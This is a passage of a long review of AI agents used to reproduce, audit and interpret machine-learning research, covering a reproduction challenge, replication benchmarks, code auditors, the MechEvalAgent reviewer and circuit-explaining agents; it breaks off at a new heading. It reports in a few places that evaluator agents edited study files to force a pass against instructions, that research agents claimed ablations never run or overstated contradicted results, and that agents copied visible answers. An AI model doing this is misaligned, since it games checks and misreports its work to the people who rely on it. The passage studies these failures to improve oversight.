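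Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. Participants verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, including 266 papers (12%) that they reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

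By comparison, *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for this year's ML Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event where researchers present reproduction studies. The agents checked far more work, but most of their results received much less scrutiny.

A program called the Logbook Judge gave the verdicts. Under Hugging Face's rules, a full reproduction or a full falsification of a claim earned two points, a toy-scale reproduction earned one, and anything else earned nothing. Rewarding full reproduction and full falsification equally is sensible because it gives participants no reason to favor either result. But reporting an inconclusive test earned nothing, so the rules encouraged definite answers.

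A toy-scale test uses a small part of the data, a simpler task or a far weaker model. It can be informative if the claim should hold at any size, but it often tests something other than the claim. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about deception probes, tools that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The paper used a coding task in which a model learns to cheat during training to study how deception develops. For the logbook's experiment, JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, and it solved two. The experiment involved no training or probes, but JIghomena expected a point for each of two claims.

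Another logbook, also titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* (2026), concerned a claim that models allowed to write the parts of an answer in any order mostly solve problems they could also solve by writing from left to right. The participant again gave five problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, which got four right. The participant called this result "directionally consistent" with the claim without having compared the two ways of writing. The verdicts in both logbooks are the participants' own, and the judge may have rejected them.

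Using a different model did not always make a test toy-scale. Participants could replace an expensive commercial model with an open model of similar ability and still get full marks, provided the original model was not itself the subject of the research and they documented the change. This made many papers affordable to test, but it also means that a "falsified" claim may be true of the original model and false only of its replacement.

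The judge's accuracy matters at this scale because the totals work out to about 16 claim verdicts per paper. (The 35,908 apparently counts a claim again for each logbook that covers it, since there are about five claims per logbook.) If verdicts were spread evenly and errors were independent, a judge that wrongly accepted a falsification 1.6% of the time would produce a "falsified" claim in 23% of papers, even if every claim at the conference were true. People confirmed some of the errors, so not every claim was true, but the 23% cannot serve as an error rate for the conference without a measured error rate for the judge.

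The leaderboard gives another reason for caution. Another user recounted the scores in a reply to a post by ProCreations, who finished second. The leading entrant had filed 363 logbooks, about 19 a day, and received full marks on 1,930 of 1,941 claims, or 99.4%. SAI's system could reproduce only about 30% of the claims in a typical oral paper. Participants chose their own papers, so the leader may have picked ones that took few resources to test. The leader may also have been unusually skilled, and the judge may have been too lenient. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

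Where people did look closely, the reruns found real mistakes. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss function (the formula that training is meant to minimise) from the one in its theory. In one evaluation, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long for processing, had distorted the scores. Some claims had held up in short experiments but failed in longer ones. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Further review also overturned some of the findings that a claim was false. Abid concludes that people still have to identify flawed assumptions and interpret long runs.

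### Testing agents on papers that do reproduce

The best way to learn how often the agent is at fault is to give it papers whose results are known to reproduce. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to recheck published work, had already confirmed that each paper's original code and data gave the published results.

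The agents had to write their own code, which is harder than rerunning the authors' code. One language model read the paper and extracted a description of the methods without any results. Another copied the tables and blanked out the numbers. The agent then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and wrote a program to fill in each table. It was not allowed to see the paper or the authors' code. In earlier versions, agents that could see the results often just copied them.

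Regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one quantity is related to another, were the most common numbers to recover, making up about a third of the total. Depending on the agent, between 75% and 91% of the coefficients it produced had the right sign. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%. For the best agent, over 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors (the usual margin for statistical uncertainty) of the published value. These shares exclude the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, 19% on average.

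The highest and lowest scores came from the same language model, GPT-5.4. It got 91% of signs right in OpenCode, a program that gives the model its tools and manages its work, and 75% in another such program, mini-SWE-agent. The papers were the same too, so the 16-point difference has nothing to do with the quality of the research. OpenCode also used many more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so part of its advantage may come from spending longer on each paper.

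Kohler and colleagues graded each number by its distance from the published one and averaged the grades for each paper. The best agent got an A or B, roughly within 20%, on only 63% of the papers for which it produced results. If low grades are treated as signs of error, the other 37% were false alarms, since the published numbers did follow from the authors' code. Suppose an agent with this record examined a set of papers in which one in ten failed to reproduce, and scored badly on all of those. Only about 23% of its low grades would point to a paper with a real problem. An agent that has the authors' code should raise fewer false alarms, but the SAI and Hugging Face totals would be much easier to interpret if either project had included a set of papers known to reproduce.

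A second run can also give different results from the first. Kohler and colleagues repeated 20 of the papers with two of their agents. The average grades were fairly stable, but 25% to 32% of matched coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors between runs.

The team had a language model compare each failed result with the original code to find the cause of the failure. The most common cause was that the paper's description of the method was incomplete or did not match the code. Mistakes by the agent were the second most common cause, and were much rarer among the strongest agents. Other failures came from missing data or from the step that extracted the methods.

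This ranking is tentative. When people checked a sample, they agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful, but they confirmed the stated cause in only 33 of 49 cases. They were unsure about ten and rejected the other six. Using Claude to assign the causes also changed the share attributed to the agents.

Some failures result from both an omission in the paper and a wrong guess by the agent. In one study the data recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper did not state which number meant the Democrats. One agent guessed 100 and got a poor grade. Another correctly guessed 200. The omission appears as an error only in the first agent's record. Better agents will therefore make papers look better documented than they are, unless they also report what they had to guess.

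Agents are improving at this work. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to replicate papers. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers held out from its training. Its reward during training came from an automated judge, and Hughes reports that the judge's scores agree with human assessments. This agreement matters because an agent trained on a judge's scores will also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

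### Finding broken code without running it

Since full reruns are expensive, it helps to know how much an agent can find by reading the code. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this using complaints from real users. Most machine-learning code is on GitHub, where anyone who has trouble with it can post a public "issue". The team collected 7,553 issues about reproducibility from the code of 1,149 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. It gave agents each paper and its code, but not the issues, and asked for a ranked list of likely problems. The agents could not run anything.

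The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had these results on the 280 papers from ICLR 2026, counting its top ten findings:

| Measure | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all issues found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one issue found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Papers with every issue found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The paper's headline figure of about 90% is the most generous of the six. A finding could count as related if it named the right set of missing files but the wrong file. That standard is good enough for deciding which papers need a closer look, but the 25.4% is more relevant to someone trying to fix the code. GPT-5.5 also judged whether its own findings matched.

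An agent could score well by always listing common complaints, such as missing files or unspecified software versions. Li and colleagues tested for this with 150 issues that the code's authors had later fixed. They gave the agents the repaired code and checked whether they still listed the old problem. GPT-5.5 did so in 3.5% of papers, so its findings did depend on what was in the code. Li and colleagues call this figure a false positive rate, but it covers only the repaired problem, not the agent's other findings. Every paper in the set also had at least one known issue, so the test does not show how often an agent would object to code that works.

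The team examined 89 cases in which the agent's top finding did not match a paper's only recorded issue, and judged that all 89 findings had concrete support in the files. Many of these findings may be real errors, since users often report only the first problem they run into, but nobody ran the code to confirm them.

More than half of the issues were what Li and colleagues call a silent wrong setup, where nothing crashes but the files or settings do not match the paper. The agents were best at finding these, followed by code that fails immediately. They did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that finishes but gives the wrong number. A checker most needs to run the experiment to find these last two kinds of problem. But reading the code first costs an average of $1.26 per paper and is an obvious way to decide which experiments are worth rerunning. FabScore works in much the same order,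 and the auditor that Luo and colleagues built also improved greatly once it could read logs and code.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues let their agent, AuditOwl, write small programs to check suspected errors. AuditOwl examined 100 randomly chosen papers, 87 of which had code it could retrieve, and reported 609 discrepancies. About half came with a check that a person could run. Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and considered two wrong and another ten trivial. This is strong evidence that most of the reported discrepancies are real, but it doesn't show how many problems AuditOwl missed.

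Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it tried to trace. If ICML's oral papers are similar, SAI's system could not have fully reproduced most of them, however good it was, because some of the necessary code was never published. Incomplete code is a fault in a paper and prevents others from detecting worse faults, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

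### What a matching number confirms

Code can also rerun successfully when the comparison it makes is unfair. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, describes a colleague who spent three months trying to improve on min-p, a method for choosing each next word when a language model writes. The paper on min-p had been one of the highest-rated at ICLR 2025. The colleague discovered that he could make almost any such method look like the best available if he did not control for how much tuning each one received. A rerun would repeat the unfair comparison. To expose it, somebody has to think of running a new experiment in which every method gets equal tuning.

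Rerunning code can confirm a number in a paper, but it doesn't check the step from that number to the paper's conclusion. Mathematicians can get a much stronger guarantee from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has to read every line of such a proof, and people mainly need to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

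## Machine review of interpretability studies

Proof checkers can rarely verify claims about what a neural network is doing, but interpretability experiments are easy to rerun. They need only a model, some code and computing time, and a reviewer can test many of the claims directly by changing a component and seeing how the output changes. For these reasons, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". Tan thinks agents can already run the experiments, and that the harder task now is to review and trust their work.

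Tan's group built an automated reviewer of interpretability studies, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, tests it on 30 studies.

### What MechEvalAgent checks

The reviewer receives a study's plan, code and data, a walkthrough explaining how to run the code, and the final report. It marks each item on a list of about 20 as a pass or a fail. The items fall under three headings:

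- **Coherence.** Do the plan, code, results and conclusions match? Are the effects large enough to matter, and does the report give error bars or something similar? If an agent did the research, did it follow its instructions?
- **Reproducibility.** MechEvalAgent runs the code and looks for crashes, mistakes and needless repetition. The same model then repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report, so that it cannot copy the answer. The new numbers must be within 5% of the old ones and lead to the same conclusions.
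- **Generalizability.** Does the finding hold for another model and for new data? If the study proposes a method, does it work on a similar task? One successful example is enough, and the agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

MechEvalAgent reviews each study three times, and an item passes only if all three runs pass it. This helps counter Claude Code's bias against negative verdicts. If each run passes a faulty item 30% of the time and the runs are independent, all three will pass it 2.7% of the time.

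The rule also produces more false alarms. If each run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time, the item will fail overall 14% of the time. With about ten reproducibility items, even a flawless study would have a 79% chance of failing at least one.

### What it found in 30 studies

Ten of the studies were replications, in which an agent tried to rediscover a published result. In another ten, an agent worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human research.

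| Studies | Items passed | Agreement with human rater | Studies without error bars or similar | Human time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent replications | 75.0% | 86.4% | 10 of 10 | 1.0 hours |
| Agent answers to open questions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours |
| Human-written repositories | 78.9% | 80.5% | 4 of 10 | 3.35 hours |

MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for an agent's study and about an hour for a human one.

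Over 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, but the three-run rule could account for much of that rate, and some of the failures are harmless. For example, a study fails one item if its code repeats a computation without adding anything. Human raters agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdict on that item only 30% to 40% of the time.

At least one coherence failure turned up in 80% of the 30 studies. Missing error bars are enough to account for this figure, since 24 studies lacked them. They also account for most of the small difference between human and agent studies in the share of items passed.

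More serious coherence failures were rarer. In seven studies the code departed from the plan, in seven the agent or author did not justify important choices, and in two the effects were negligible. Studies failed the five consistency items 27.3% of the time on average. If that is a simple average, only about one study in 30 had a conclusion that contradicted its own recorded results.

### The circuit that kept −4.2% of performance

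One study with such a contradiction was a replication of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), probably the best-known work on circuits in language models. GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another.

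To test the circuit, they replaced the activity of all the other heads with an average and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. The measure uses logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities:

performance retained = (average logit of right name − wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

The full model's difference was 3.56, and the circuit retained 87% of it. The agent's circuit retained −4.2%, yet the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the circuit.

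If the agent's full model also had a logit difference of 3.56, the difference for its circuit was about −0.15. A logit difference of d makes the right name e^d times as likely as the wrong one. The full model would therefore typically make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", while the circuit would make "Mary" 0.86 times as likely, which is close to chance. MechEvalAgent described the circuit as worse than random, which slightly overstates the result, because without error bars we can't tell whether −0.15 differs from zero.

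The agent should have concluded that its chosen heads could not do the task by themselves in this test, and then checked whether the circuit or the test was at fault. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that even the published circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on how they disabled the rest of the model. The agent could have tested the 26 published heads the same way it tested its own. A score near 87% would have suggested that the agent chose the wrong heads, and a score near zero that the test was faulty.

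Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, so leaving out a few minor heads would not explain the result.

A negative score is not especially strange either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to select 5% of the connections in GPT-2 for this task, and one of the resulting circuits scored −0.12 on the same type of sentence the method had used to find it. Bai and colleagues suspect that their agent was confident because it remembered the published result.

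Tan describes a similar failure in which an agent "validated" the components it had chosen only by checking whether they were on the list it had chosen them from, without running any experiment.

### The circuit that mattered less than random components

In another study, an agent looked for the circuit that recognises when a question cannot be answered from the text provided. When the agent removed this circuit from the model, it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, yet the agent still presented the circuit as important. MechEvalAgent pointed out the contradiction, while the human rater noted only that the justification was insufficient.

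The agent should have withdrawn the claim that its circuit was especially important, since its own test did not support it. But the circuit could still matter, because another part of the network may take over when it is removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the right name into the answer, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads started doing the same job. The random components may also have included some that the model needs for every task.

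*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies a more careful version of this test to four published circuits. It compares the effect of removing each circuit with the effect of removing 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the published circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases when the random circuits were drawn only from the rest of the model, but in only three of the four when they could be drawn from anywhere in the model.

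For two of the circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone, but only when the team replaced activity with activity from a similar sentence instead of setting it to zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that removal tests are not enough to judge a circuit.

Averaging the random sets can also mislead. Suppose removing the circuit does 1 unit of damage, 90 random sets do 0.5 units each, and ten sets that happen to include something vital do 9.2 units each. The random average is 1.37, so the ratio is 0.73, even though the circuit did more damage than 90 of the 100 sets. The agent should have reported where its circuit ranked among the random sets. To pass the test that Shi and colleagues used, the circuit would have had to do more damage than at least 96 of the 100. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this kind of ranking for 75 circuits, all of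 which ranked above all 100 random sets of connections.

### How far to trust the reviewer

The human raters found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them, a recall of 77%. It also raised 51 issues that the raters had not. Its precision is between 57% and 100%, depending on how many of those issues were real.

The evidence does not narrow this range much. Three of the paper's authors did the rating, with only one reviewing each study, so agreement between raters could not be measured. They rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4 out of 5 on average for every item, but they were judging their own system, and no independent reviewer checked the 51 extra issues.

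The per-study averages in the paper's appendix imply a total of about 137 issues found only by MechEvalAgent, not 51. The averages may include every issue that anyone found, since 67, 51 and 20 add up to 138.

The agreement of over 80% is weaker evidence than it appears, because most items pass. If each issue is one failed item, MechEvalAgent disagreed with the raters 71 times, over 51 failures that only it reported and 20 that only they reported. A reviewer that passed every item would have disagreed with them 87 times.

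Agreement fell to about 45% when MechEvalAgent had only the report, or had the code but couldn't run it. Bai and colleagues found that these restricted versions marked too many items as failed, especially those about replication and generalizability. Having the code and running it both matter, but part of the drop comes from asking MechEvalAgent about experiments it couldn't run.

MechEvalAgent was right in some disagreements with raters and wrong in others. One rater criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without a reason, but MechEvalAgent found from the code that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load. In another study, the agent reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as the average over all tasks. A rater noticed that the score came from a single translation task, which MechEvalAgent missed.

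More worryingly, early versions of the evaluator sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues report that stricter instructions nearly eliminated this, but the evaluator still sometimes changed code it was supposed to run exactly as written. Giving it read-only copies of the files would protect the originals, but it could still run an altered copy. Tan said in his 2025 talk that the team did not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. They could start by planting known errors in sound studies, which would measure false alarms as well as recall.

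### Which errors it can find

Most of the problems MechEvalAgent found were reporting or method errors. One agent, studying how a model predicts acronyms, calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset, so the shortcut made the result look worse. *MechEvalAgent*, a 2025 blog post by three of the team, describes agents that used words such as "ablation" and "causality" without knowing what the procedures involve. Some claimed to have run ablations that were not in the code, much like the fabrications that FabScore detects.

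In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts reproducibility as a basic integrity check but objects to using it and similar signals to decide which science is good, partly because false effects can also replicate. She lists MechEvalAgent among the tools that treat statistical significance as a sign of quality. This is a little unfair, because MechEvalAgent's item on significance asks only that a study report its uncertainty. Her objection applies better to the item on effect size. An agent that reported a circuit retaining −4.2% of performance, and concluded that the circuit had failed, might still fail that item because the effect was so small.

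The generalizability check comes closest to testing the framework of circuits and features. If a circuit is a real unit of a network's computation, knowing about it should help predict what happens in another model or with new sentences. If well-run studies kept producing circuits that didn't help with these predictions, that would cast doubt on the idea of a circuit itself.

In practice, the check was too lenient to provide such evidence. None of the 20 agent-made studies failed it, not even the two with the −4.2% and 0.73 results. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only a general claim, such as whether early layers played the same role in a new model. If one success in three attempts is enough to pass, a finding that holds in only a third of models will pass about 70% of the time. According to the blog post, the part of the system that designs the new questions "often misses the point".

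A single new example is a poor test because circuits can depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on versions with filler text, and −0.62 on versions that mentioned a third person. It is also unclear how much a failure should count against a circuit. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings should carry over from one model to another.

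Even a much stricter version of the check would assume that a circuit or a localised concept is the right kind of answer. It would test whether the proposed structure appears again, but not whether a different description predicts the model's behaviour better. The twelve directions for the months in the earlier example could appear in a second model and pass, although both models store the months as a ring. To test the assumption, a checker would have to compare how well rival descriptions predict the results of the same new experiments.

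The tasks also favoured circuits. The agent in the sarcasm study was instructed to identify a precise circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour, and other checklist items tested whether the agent had pursued the goal it was given. An agent that found sarcasm spread across the network would have risked failing those items. But at least two of the open questions, on how models represent uncertainty and how they interpret misspelled words, did ask whether the model used explicit circuits at all.

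## AI agents that explain circuits and find features

MechEvalAgent reviews finished interpretability studies, but other agents do part of the research themselves. Some receive a circuit that researchers have already located and must work out what each component does. Others receive a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and must find the feature that represents it. In both tasks, the agent runs an experiment, interprets the result and chooses the next experiment.

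### How an agent investigates a circuit

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and gave it six circuits from published research. The smallest has eight attention heads, which help GPT-2 small complete acronyms. The largest has 64 heads, which help LLaMA-7B keep track of which object is in which box. The agent investigated one component at a time. It started with 20 example sentences and some measurements on ten of them, then repeated three steps:

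1. It reads the results of the previous round.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments, writes new sentences where it needs them, and states the purpose of each experiment.

The agent had three main tools: attention patterns, which show the earlier words a head takes information from; the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the words it favours; and activation patching. When the agent finished studying a component, it wrote a short description of it. Claude then grouped the components by function without running more experiments. In total, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component.

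One of the heads belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues traced, which supplies the recipient's name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the agent's first three examples, the head gave the recipient's name a weight between 0.81 and 0.87. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head responds only to acts of giving and that it picks whichever name comes early in the sentence. It then tried sentences about talking and listening, swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. These are good tests because the competing explanations all fit the original sentences but predict different results on the new ones.

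The final description was less careful. The agent wrote that the head picks out the person who is not acting, which is close to the published account, but added that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim none of its experiments had tested.

### No clear gain from the extra experiments

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a much simpler system that ran the same instruments on ten sentences, gave Claude all the output at once and asked for a description. GPT-5 then matched each description from either system to the closest expert description. The simpler system did about as well as the agent, and neither agreed with the experts consistently.

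The extra rounds of experiments therefore brought no reliable gain on this measure, but the measure is coarse. GPT-5 chose from only two to seven expert descriptions for each circuit. One circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, has just two. One describes all of its attention heads and the other all of its MLPs, the parts of a network that process each position separately. Someone who knew only whether a component was a head or an MLP could have matched it correctly. As Haklay and colleagues point out, an agent also gets no credit in this comparison for ruling out other explanations.

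*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports a more favourable result. Its agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on specially written texts. In Google's Gemma 2 models, this improved on one-shot explanations. Both findings can be right, since this one concerns single features and the other concerns parts of a circuit.

### Where the published label was doubtful

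A mismatch with the experts could also mean the experts were wrong. Researchers had labelled one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token" head, meaning it takes its information from the word just before. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them.

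That is too low for the plain label, but the label has some basis, because a head with no preference would land on the previous token far less often in all but very short texts. The label also came from work on sentences like the one about Mary and John, whereas the 150 examples came from general text. The researchers who studied acronyms called three similar heads "fuzzy previous token heads", and that kind of label might suit this head too.

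The published description of the object-tracking circuit raised a larger doubt. It puts 40 heads in a group that fetches the correct object, so that "Box F contains the" ends with "apple". Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples and found that only 12 heads attended most to the correct object more than half the time. One head did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output favoured a wrong object. The 40 heads may still fetch the right object together, but an agent that described that one head accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published account.

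In both cases, the agent's contribution was to disagree. People noticed the disagreement, designed the larger test and ran it.

### A circuit that the model remembered

The "Mary and John" circuit is also a poor test because the answer is probably in language models' training data. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, describes the circuit as the most-replicated task in its field. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it, without tools or web access. Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and put at least 16 of the 18 in the right groups (the study left out the eight backup heads). GPT-5, which was marking the answers, could also recall parts of the circuit.

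Claude did not mention during the investigation that it recognised the task. Most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, although the one-shot system called one head a "name mover", Wang and colleagues' name for it. Claude's answers were also imperfect, which makes memorisation easy to miss, because one might expect a model that has memorised the answers to get them all right.

Informed guessing can have a similar effect. When asked about the object-tracking circuit, Claude replied that it had no specific information. It then described how such a circuit would have to work, and its description broadly matched the published one.

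To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments. They shuffled each set of measurements at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

reported result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent gets the true measurements, and at α = 1 it gets only noise. If it were reciting the circuit from memory, its accuracy should hardly change as α rises. Accuracy fell substantially, but only once α was above 0.7.

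An agent could cope with results that are 70% noise if the shuffle differs from sentence to sentence. Suppose a head gives the right name a weight of 0.8. At α = 0.7, that weight falls to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while a randomly chosen word gets an extra 0.56. In a single sentence, the random word would have more weight. But an agent that compares ten sentences can still find the pattern, because the 0.56 goes to a different word each time while the 0.24 always goes to the right name. At α = 0.9, the right name's weight is only 0.08, which is easy to overlook.

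Memory could also explain the flat part of the curve, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The fall above 0.7 shows that the agent used its measurements, but memory may still have played a part when the measurements were clean. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so even a model that knew the answer could have reported what the noise seemed to show. A better test would use circuits whose answers nobody has published.

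### Testing whether two heads do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also looked for a way to score an agent without any expert description. They reasoned that if two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions mostly unchanged.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which words it attends to, and the output and value weights (OV) determine what it passes on from them. The team swapped each set separately between two heads, h₁ and h₂, and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved:

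distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The team computed it for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They could then ask whether a proposed grouping puts similar heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

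s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at a distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. A head that would fit better in another group scores below zero. The averages for each circuit were:

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
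| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, and neither consistently beat the other. The experts did clearly better on three of the five circuits. On the circuit for colours, even the expert groups scored only 0.02, so either those groups are barely distinct or the measure cannot detect the difference.

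Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, and it has gaps. It tests how an agent groups the heads but not its descriptions of them, so a good grouping with five wrong descriptions would get full marks. Two heads that do very little on the 40 examples would look interchangeable whatever their functions. Heads from neighbouring layers may also look alike partly because a head's weights are adapted to its layer. Still, on four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts, and the measure does not depend on anything a language model could have memorised.

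### Circuits with a known answer

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) also avoided published circuits, by using 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. These programs give the true function of each of the 163 components. They left out two networks based on the "Mary and John" task because a model might remember it.

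Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing the component's activity. If the test goes against the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in all. At the end it assigns the component one of five roles, describes in words what the component does, and states what the whole network computes. Two language models marked the written answers, and the lower mark counted. The team ran the agent on four models:

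| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The percentages for roles are less impressive than they look, because most components of each type share one role. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are labeled "mapper", and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are labeled "aggregator". Calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time without any experiment, and Qwen's 67% is barely higher. Writing descriptions is a harder test. The best agent scored 0.59 on it, where a partly correct description counts as half correct.

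One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x, so the input c, x, a produces 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its first component marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and its second component averages these marks over all positions so far. An agent correctly wrote that the second component computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. A component that attended only to the x's would average a row of 1s and always output 1.

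The planned test for that component could not have exposed the mistake. It replaced the component's output with an average value and checked whether the network's answers changed. They would change under either explanation, because the network depends on the component. To tell the two explanations apart, the agent would have had to check whether the component gives the same weight to every position.

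Human raters scored such test plans from 0 to 2 on a sample of 17 components. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, averaging 1.71, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.24. The raters agreed only moderately about the plans, so small differences in score mean little. Barely half of GPT-5.4's code ran, so many of its good plans produced no evidence. The models rarely had trouble forming hypotheses. One of the researchers judged that 16 of the 17 hypotheses from each of the three commercial models followed fully from the observations.

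The tests improved the final answers only modestly. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the quality of the descriptions fell by 0.01 to 0.07, and the share of correct accounts of the whole task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points. An agent can often guess what a network computes from the sample inputs and outputs, and a good guess gets the same mark as a tested explanation. The team also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code without the prescribed stages. It did just as well at describing the whole task, with 77% correct, although it ran a causal test on only 15 of the networks and never loaded four of them.

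So a benchmark that grades only the final answer will not show whether an agent did the research, even when the answer is new to the agent.

### Backup heads in a real language model

Networks trained to run short programs are tidier than real language models, so Khan and colleagues tested three of the agents on ten components of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had linked to sums of the form A + B + C. Khan and colleagues compared the agents' descriptions with roles they had worked out themselves, through experiments on 99 sums that the model gets right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

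Several components in this set appear to matter more than they do. When the output of one late MLP is read with the logit lens, the correct answer is among the top five candidates in 57% of the sums, but removing that MLP lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often took such readings as proof that a component matters.

In a harder case, Claude first proposed that a certain head carries the number C to the end of the sum. It removed the head, saw no loss of accuracy and rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup for two others, removed those two as well, and found that the head now mattered. In the researchers' own measurements, removing the head with the other two gone cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Claude's result shows that an agent can revise a hypothesis after a negative result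 and design an experiment that explains that result.

### Searching 131,072 features

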